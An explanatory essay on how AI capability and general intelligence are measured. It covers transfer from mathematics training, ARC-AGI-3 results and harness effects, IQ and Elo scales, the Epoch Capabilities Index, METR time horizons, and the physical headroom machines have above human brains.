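*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence. Chollet's measure also leaves open whether there is a single capacity, because a system could raise its average learning efficiency across tasks by learning languages from very few examples while still needing millions to learn to walk. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) nevertheless infers from his definition that a more intelligent agent must also be more general.

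### Training a language model on mathematics alone

AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can make exact copies of a learner and train each copy differently. They usually start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it further in one of two ways. In supervised tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

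In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, using the same mathematics problems. A larger model generated the solutions for supervised tuning. The table gives percentage scores before and after training. Its middle column shows the supervised copy that did better at mathematics, out of two.

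| Test | Base model | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
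| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised all the other scores, though only slightly for following instructions. Supervised tuning raised two of the eight and lowered the rest. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 models that other groups had trained. They think reinforcement learning does less damage because it works on responses the model already produces, whereas supervised tuning pushes the model towards text that another model wrote. In their measurements, reinforcement learning also changed the activity inside the networks less, which supports this explanation.

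Some of these changes may reflect the format of the answers rather than the models' ability. The test of spotting invented facts asks for a yes or a no, so random guessing would score about 50%. The supervised copy scored 2.3%, which suggests that it rarely gave a usable answer, not that it had lost the ability to tell fact from fiction. The very large rise in planning scores may also have come partly from learning the expected answer format.

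Supervised tuning can improve performance on closely related tasks. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a small model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 13% to 55% after it was trained on examples of how to disprove false mathematical claims. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%.

### Learning something new or using what is already there

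A model may improve on an untrained subject because it learned something new that applies there, or because training taught it to use knowledge it already had. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence on this question in *When Domains Interact*. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a single subject. The subjects included logic problems about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth, and puzzles of 36 other kinds. The table shows each copy's gain in percentage points.

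| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on problems about liars improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. The liar problems probably didn't teach it algebra. Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training text, so almost any practice at solving problems was enough to help it use what it had learned. Logic and puzzles were probably rarer in that text, and the model improved greatly on them only when it was trained on them directly.

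The science scores should also be interpreted with caution. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the base model started at about 10%. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing. Much of that gain must have come from the model putting more of its answers in the required format.

Other experiments fit the same explanation. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, although the model remained poor at the games. The algebra gain is therefore very unlikely to have come from skill at the games.

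Transfer seems weak when a model doesn't already have the relevant knowledge. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned to arrange numbers in a search tree, a branching structure that makes each number quick to find. This did little to help them build a similar tree for points with two coordinates, which requires an extra operation. Even when the original task was reworded as a realistic story, they improved only modestly.

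Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a less favourable result than Huan and colleagues. Across 18 open models, reinforcement learning on average raised scores by 2.87 points in the subjects it covered and lowered them by 3.19 points elsewhere, although individual models varied widely. They also trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in coding, and one in less structured fields such as medicine and law. Overall, none of the three improved significantly outside the area it was trained on. Mathematics training helped with coding but lowered scores in the less structured fields.

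Differences between the starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues' small model had already learned from the worked reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so it probably had less untapped ability for further training to bring out. When they repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model without that preparation, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points. All the models in these controlled experiments are small by current standards, and larger ones might transfer more of what they learn.

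### Training on several subjects together

Yang and colleagues also compared three specialists, each trained on one subject, with single models trained on all three.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate specialists | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| One model, subjects mixed together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |
| One model, logic then mathematics then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
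| One model, science then mathematics then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |

The mixed model averaged 71.9, slightly above the specialists' 69.7, so learning three subjects did little to hurt its performance. However, its lead depends on its logic score, and elsewhere Yang and colleagues report 97.7% for a model trained on logic alone. Their two figures for logic specialists differ by more than the mixed model's lead, so it would be safer to say that the mixed model kept up with the specialists.

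The order of training mattered much more. Teaching science first and logic last produced an average of only 56.3, partly because later training damaged what the model had already learned. A model trained on science and then mathematics lost roughly a third of its science ability. People also forget, but few would lose that much by studying mathematics.

Combining subjects in training can help one at the expense of another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), adding puzzles to mathematics training raised mathematics scores from 47.48 to 49.72 but lowered coding scores. Goldfeder and colleagues warned about this effect, called negative transfer, but here it was far too small to make general models impractical.

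### Learning an unfamiliar game

A new game is a more direct test of the ability to learn. In Chollet's first puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to find the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on those puzzles and 90.4% on a harder second set in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

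By then ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had released a third version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning.

A system's score depends on how quickly it learns. The score for each level it completes is the square of a ratio, the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the system needed, capped at 100%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%, not 10%. The person used for comparison is the second best of ten first-time players, so most people would not score 100% either. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

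The table shows how the best scores on unpublished games changed during 2026. The March figure is the one ARC Prize first reported. ARC Prize gave a best score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, in an April revision of its paper.

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Standard | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
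| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | 99.9% |

A harness is the program that connects a model to a task. In these tests, it sends the model each new state of the game as text, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still access. The two Astra scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* differ because the two harnesses handle earlier play differently. In the standard harness, the model must rely on notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long histories instead of leaving them out.

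OpenAI had already argued that memory was the problem. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier play. Without them, it had to work out the game again after every move.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning setting turned off, far more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The harness clearly matters a great deal, but the headline overstates its role. OpenAI's harness supplies memory, not knowledge of the games, and a person who kept only a few notes after each move and forgot everything else would struggle too. The ability to work out the rules is therefore in the model, but the model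 needs a good memory to use it. Astra is less good at deciding for itself what to write down.

A harness can also contain the solution. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had designed for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the ability behind the high score came from the harness's designers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark.

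In OpenAI's harness at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than machines even after machines could complete the games, and it acknowledges that they did not. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that Chollet had also said in advance that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards general intelligence.

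This is much stronger evidence of a broad ability to learn than the experiments on small models. But counting actions measures only experience within the game, not what Astra had learned beforehand, which may have included practice on similar games. Chollet's formula would count this earlier learning as priors. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

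### Uneven abilities and the first day at work

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on games that untrained people could finish. If a single capacity determined how well a system did at everything, its results should not be this uneven. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney conclude that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing".

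Human abilities are uneven too, but Sol's profile was stranger. A chess master may be a poor cook but could learn to cook fairly well, and a person who can do research in mathematics rarely has trouble with a simple video game.

Part of the gap came from the missing memory, and Astra closed most of the rest within about two months. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues that people too often expect AI to improve only at what it can already do, although it has kept gaining new abilities. One model's weaknesses are therefore poor evidence of what machines can never do. They are better evidence that performance depends on several things, including memory, knowledge and reasoning, any of which can hold a system back if it is lacking.

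Learning after deployment is a more persistent weakness. Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. The model can still learn from what it reads during a task, as Astra did in the games, but it starts the next task without that information unless the information was saved. In August 2026, Bostrom compared working with current AI to having a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

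This does not necessarily rule out general intelligence, because a similar condition occurs in people. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, but he still scored above average on an IQ test. Few people would say he had stopped being intelligent. His case suggests that reasoning and lasting memory are separate abilities, which counts against the view that intelligence is a single thing.

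Developers try to compensate for the missing memory by letting models write notes for later use. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) tested this with 11 models. Notes about small steps improved performance on other tasks, but notes about how to do a whole task made it worse. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), notes a model had built up for working with PDF files in one professional role lowered its scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points when it used them in another. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected this, since different jobs share many small steps but few complete procedures.

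### What clear evidence of far transfer would look like

In studies of people, Sala and Gobet ask for tests before and after the training, and for two comparison groups, one that does nothing extra and one that does another activity. The evidence would be convincing if the trained group did better than the group doing another activity on many different kinds of test, and still did better years later.

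Experiments on models need an active comparison group as well. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on mathematics and another, for just as long, on unrelated problems, rewarding both for correct answers in the right form. They would then teach both copies something absent from the original training text, such as an invented language, so that neither had existing knowledge of it to draw on. If the mathematics copy needed 1,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy and the other copy needed 10,000, learning mathematics would have made the model a better learner of that language.

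A single result like this might only mean that mathematics and the invented language shared some elements. If the same effect appeared across dozens of unrelated subjects and in several families of models, it would be hard to explain unless training had improved a general ability to learn.

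## Can intelligence be measured above the human range?

Better tests of learning would show whether one system learns faster than another, but someone who calls a machine "ten times as intelligent" as a person is claiming more than that. The phrase, like Wang's "1000x smarter", has meaning only on a scale with a true zero and equal units, and most scales of ability have neither.

### Ranks, intervals and ratios

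Finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale, which shows who was faster but not by how much. Celsius is an interval scale, on which every degree is the same size, so the change from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the change from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts from absolute zero, and in Kelvin the warmer temperature is only about 3.5% higher.

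A number can be on a ratio scale without measuring ability on a ratio scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. The first score is 50% higher, but that doesn't mean the first person is 50% better at maths. That would follow only if marks were proportional to skill at answering such questions, and if that skill were the same thing as being good at maths. A sprinter's time meets both conditions, but a footballer's sprint time, though just as exact, does not, because running twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as good at football.

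Legg and Hutter's measure has a true zero, but its values depend on how someone chooses to weight the environments. One machine can be ten times as fast or ten times as cheap as another, since time and money are measured on ratio scales, but neither means that it is ten times as intelligent.

### Why IQ cannot go much higher

An IQ score gives a person's rank within a population. Test makers give a test to a large sample, put the total scores in order, and convert each position into a number on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 means doing better than about 84% of people, and 130 means doing better than about 98%. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test makers chose that curve.

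An IQ of 200 would be 6.67 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about one person in 80 billion ranks that high, and that is roughly ten times the number of people alive. Even the person who ranked first among all 8.2 billion would have an IQ of only about 195. Major tests use far smaller samples, typically about 2,200 adults, in which the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 150. No sample could show what test performance should earn a score of 200.

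A machine that answered every question correctly would rank above everyone in the sample, but its rank would not show how far above. Adding machines to the population would not solve this. Suppose test makers ranked people together with an equal number of copies of the machine. A person of average intelligence would then be ahead of only a quarter of the population, so her IQ would fall from 100 to about 90 even though her ability had not changed.

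### Elo ratings

Chess players use a scale that does extend past humans. The physicist Arpad Elo designed it to predict results from the difference between two players' ratings:

Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If the ratings are equal, each player's expected score is 0.5. If A is 400 points ahead, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91, and if A is 800 points ahead, it is 0.99. After each game, both ratings change according to how far the result differed from the expected score. With a common setting for the size of these changes, a favourite with an expected score of 0.91 gains about 1 point for a win and loses about 9 for a defeat.

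Each 400-point increase in a chess player's rating multiplies their odds of winning by ten. "Ten times as good at chess" can therefore have an exact meaning, as Lewis notes, if it refers to those odds. But the ratings have no true zero, because adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

The Elo formula doesn't require either player to be human. If one program is 400 points above the best human and another is 400 points above that program, the second should score 0.99 against the human, even if they never play. This assumes that a single number describes each player's strength, which is not always true. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, yet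 a human amateur could beat their program.

Ratings also become less informative when the best players hardly ever lose. If one chess program wins 2 games in 100 against another and draws the rest, its score of 0.51 puts it only 7 rating points ahead, even if it understands the game much better. Organisers of computer tournaments now start games from unbalanced positions because the best programs would otherwise draw almost every time.

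### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks can take the place of opponents. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare models that have never taken the same test. Their formula is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The symbols have these meanings:

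- C_m is the ability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, which is the ability a model needs to score 50% on it.
- α_b is the slope, or how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

With every slope set to 1, this is the Elo formula in different units. The abilities, difficulties and slopes are unknown at first, so a computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

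An invented example shows how the method links models with no test in common. Assume that both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 50% | 3 |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0, the old model's ability is also 0. The middle model's score of 88% on the easy benchmark puts its ability at 2. Its score of 27% on the hard benchmark puts that benchmark's difficulty 1 unit higher, at 3. The new model's ability is also 3. The formula then predicts that the old model would score about 5% on the hard benchmark.

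The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty wouldn't change the predictions, nor would halving all of these values and doubling the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The second number is about 15% higher, but that doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15% hotter than 20 degrees.

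A gain of 15 points is three-quarters of the gap between those two models. It is much larger than the uncertainty in a typical score, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts at about 3 points either way for Claude Opus 4.5. It is also larger than the lag in academic research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the models in a typical academic study trail the best one available by 10.45 points.

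A 15-point gain, roughly 0.6 units on the original scale, raises scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. A model that scored 50% before the gain would score about 65% after it on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and about 95% on one with a slope of 5. A model already at 99% on the benchmark with a slope of 1 would gain less than one percentage point.

It is more doubtful that 15 points always represents the same amount of progress. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the choice of curve. On a curve with a slope of 1, raising a benchmark score from 27% to 50% counts as much as raising it from 73% to 88%, and other curves could fit the data about as well. He grants that a different curve probably wouldn't change the broad picture. But if each benchmark could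 have its own curve shape, the scores would show only how the models rank.

Lewis is more worried about changes in the tests. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' ability grew by 0.35 units per year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 per year afterwards. Around the same time, developers published many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and reasoning, the skills that the newest models were built for. Lewis calculates that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. This might explain some of the apparent acceleration, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

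Recent claims about the speed of progress depend on the same assumption. In November 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR reported that the score on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before that, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This comparison is sound only if a point represents the same improvement in both periods.

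Humans do not fit easily on a single scale either. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) added nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single index can reproduce both patterns, so the paper uses four separate scales.

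Whether a model is above the human range depends on the scale used. The best models were above every human level on scientific knowledge. On one set of science questions, the top model scored 94.6% and experts in the subject scored 81.2%. On abstract puzzles, the models had probably passed the average person but not the experts. These placements are uncertain because the researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, and four of their ten runs placed the human levels differently. The researchers also think the science scale mostly rewards broad recall.

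### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each AI system attempt every task six times and fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

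Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system should succeed half the time. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the system should complete 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 48 minutes.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work on its own, and models usually finish much faster. Success does not drop off sharply at the horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

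In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a system succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on how the curve continues. Suppose the longest tasks take 8 hours and a system completes 80% of them. If the curve has a slope of β = 1, the system's horizon is 21 hours. With β = 0.6 it is 40 hours, and with β = 0.4 it is 88 hours.

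Better results on short tasks can lower a model's measured horizon. According to Lewis, editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed reduces its horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

Time is a ratio scale, so one horizon can be twice as long as another, but this doesn't make the system with the longer horizon twice as intelligent. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case steady improvement in a machine would make its horizon double repeatedly.

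The doublings are not equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

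METR has since added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, such as designing a new test of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR acknowledges the difficulty of measuring capabilities in the title of its report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Timing five people on a six-month task would take two and a half years of skilled work, so researchers have to estimate the length of such tasks.

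Measuring a time horizon also requires tasks that people can finish. A machine with a one-year horizon could do what a skilled person does in a year. But a task that no person could ever complete has no human completion time, so it can't be placed on the scale.

### A scale that stops at the human level

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures only how close a system comes to matching a well-educated adult. It uses ten areas of ability from a theory that combines Cattell's and Carroll's work on human test scores. Each area is worth up to 10 percentage points, so a system that matches the adult in all of them scores 100%.

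| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues limit the score a system can get in each area. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher there. They chose this limit because they wanted to describe what one educated person can do, not the combined abilities of all experts. It also prevents a system from making up for a missing ability by being superhuman at something else.

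*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores for the ten areas lets strength in one hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero because neither could store long-term memories. That seems too harsh, since it would erase the large difference between them, but a total of 57% hides the fact that this ability is missing.

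*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that the ten areas prevent anyone from choosing only the tests a system is good at. It adds that covering many areas is not the same as coping with new conditions. A system could therefore reach 100% and still be poor at learning something outside those areas.

### When tests written by people run out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score close to the maximum. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, one extra unit of ability raises a score from 50% to 73%, but it raises a score of 98% by only about 1 point. If 1% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system will lose about 1 point, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a slightly weaker one. Harder questions help only while people can write them and know the answers.

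Contests between systems have no maximum score, because the opponents improve too. A rating in one game measures one skill, but a high average across dozens of very different games, invented after the systems were trained, would be evidence of a general ability to learn. If people choose the winner, as on websites where users vote for the better of two answers, the contest measures what people like and can recognise as good.

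Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues found the two prime factors of a 250-digit number, using about 2,700 years of computing time on a single processor core. A computer can check the answer in a tiny fraction of a second by multiplying the factors. Many proofs written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, are also hard to find but easy to check. But factoring larger numbers mostly measures computing power, and solving one famous problem shows that a system can do at least that much in one field. Solving hard problems in many fields would be better evidence of generality, though it would still leave out work whose quality is hard to check.

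Systems could also set problems for each other, so that the difficulty would rise with their ability. But a simple program can multiply two large primes and set a far more intelligent opponent the problem of factoring the product. The organisers would have to exclude such tricks, and they might not recognise all of them.

Real outcomes, such as profits, working software or patients cured, cover the widest range of tasks. Lewis considers money the least bad measure, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking how much people use AI and how it affects the economy. But outcomes depend on customers, equipment and colleagues as well as on ability. As time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies first found that AI slowed programmers down by about 20% and later found, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in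 AI are Wrong* (2026), uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests.

Forecasting avoids some of these problems. Researchers could ask people and machines to estimate the probabilities of thousands of future events in medicine, politics, business and sport, then score the estimates when the results are known. Nobody has to know the answers in advance, and success doesn't depend on equipment or customers. But forecasting is only one kind of task, and halving the average error would not make a machine twice as intelligent.

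A broader trial would give people and machines the same money, tools and time for many different projects, such as designing a drug, running a shop and settling a dispute. If a machine did better at nearly all of them, that would be good reason to think it had more general ability than the people it beat. Researchers could measure its advantage in each project in money or time saved, but they would have no natural way to combine those figures into an amount of intelligence.

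## How much room is there above human performance?

All human achievements in chess, mathematics and medicine come from brains that weigh about 1.4 kilograms and run on about 20 watts. Engineers don't have to keep to these limits, which is the main physical reason to expect a lot of room above human performance. How much of that room a machine could use depends on the task. Some tasks leave no room for improvement, and others can't be done faster than the experiments or committee decisions they depend on.

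### Nerve cells and electronics

The table compares a brain with ordinary modern equipment, in round numbers.

| | Brain | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | 200 signals from a fast-firing nerve cell | 2 billion cycles of a processor | 10 million |
| Speed of a signal | 120 metres per second in the fastest nerve fibres | 200 million metres per second in optical fibre | 1.7 million |
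| Power | 20 watts | 1 billion watts in a very large data centre | 50 million |
| Passing on knowledge | 39 bits per second in speech | 400 billion bits per second over a fast network link | 10 billion |

Light in an optical fibre travels 250 kilometres in the time the fastest nerve fibres take to carry a signal 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. The parts of a machine as large as a small country could therefore exchange signals as quickly as the two ends of a brain.

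These ratios don't compare thinking speeds. A processor does very little in each cycle, while billions of nerve cells work at the same time. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match what a brain does, though he thought the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about that many and uses 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. A billion watts would run about 1.4 million such chips if cooling and everything else used no power. So by Carlsmith's estimate the data centre would match about 1.4 million brains, not 50 million, and only if it had the right program.

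OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much speed is usable today. The company had about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model work on a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. In 88 hours the copies produced about 130 billion tokens, which are pieces of text averaging three-quarters of a word. Each copy wrote about 1,800 words a minute, only 12 times as fast as ordinary speech, but together they wrote as much as one person typing full time for 16,000 years. Most of the advantage came from the number of copies, although much of what they wrote may have been useless.

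It was also cheap. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price, or about $400 for each year of typing.

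### Copying and sharing

Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many exact copies as it has computers for, whereas a hospital that needs 1,000 surgeons has to find 1,000 people who have each trained for over a decade.

Copies can also share what they learn during training. If 1,000 copies each study different examples, the training program works out how each should adjust its parameters, averages the adjustments and applies the average to every copy, so they all learn from all the examples. Sending all the parameters of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, would take 40 seconds over the network link in the table and about 13,000 years at the rate of human speech.

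This kind of sharing works only between networks with the same structure, and only while developers are still training them. OpenAI's copies had to communicate in writing, and sent each other 2.7 million messages. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so 10,000 of them may be much less useful than 10,000 different experts. OpenAI's staff tried to reduce this problem by encouraging groups of copies to explore different approaches, then using another OpenAI program to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

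### A scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts nerve cells by dissolving brains into a uniform liquid and counting the nuclei in a sample. She found that rodent species with more nerve cells also have larger ones, so brain weight increases faster than the number of cells from one species to another. A rodent with 86 billion nerve cells, as many as a human has, would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. Among primates, brain weight increases roughly in proportion to the number of cells, and the human brain has about as many cells as expected for a primate brain of its size. She therefore describes it as a scaled-up primate brain.

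If evolution got from monkey intelligence to human intelligence mostly by enlarging the same kind of brain, then enlarging it further might help again. Evolution fairly clearly stopped because of bodily limits that engineers don't face. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis.

But the number of nerve cells is clearly not enough to explain human intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person, though 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to control movement. The cortex may matter most, and there a person has about 16 billion to the elephant's 6 billion. However, in 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion in its cortex, and pilot whales haven't developed mathematics. That may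 be because they lack hands rather than intelligence, or because their cortex works differently.

The human brain could also have an ordinary number of cells but connect them in an unusual way. Chollet would attribute much of the gap between monkeys and mathematicians to culture. The cell counts make it less likely that humans are at a natural maximum, but an engineer couldn't use them to predict what a brain ten times larger could do.

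### Where machines have passed the best humans

Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was 2,882. The best programs are rated around 3,600 on lists that compare programs with each other. If the two kinds of rating were comparable, Carlsen would be expected to score between one and two points in 100 games against one of these programs.

In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, by four games to one. The following year, AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. After centuries of human study, there was still a lot of room for better play. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players and found that their decisions became markedly better after superhuman programs appeared. This suggests that people could make some of the improvement themselves once they had better play to learn from.

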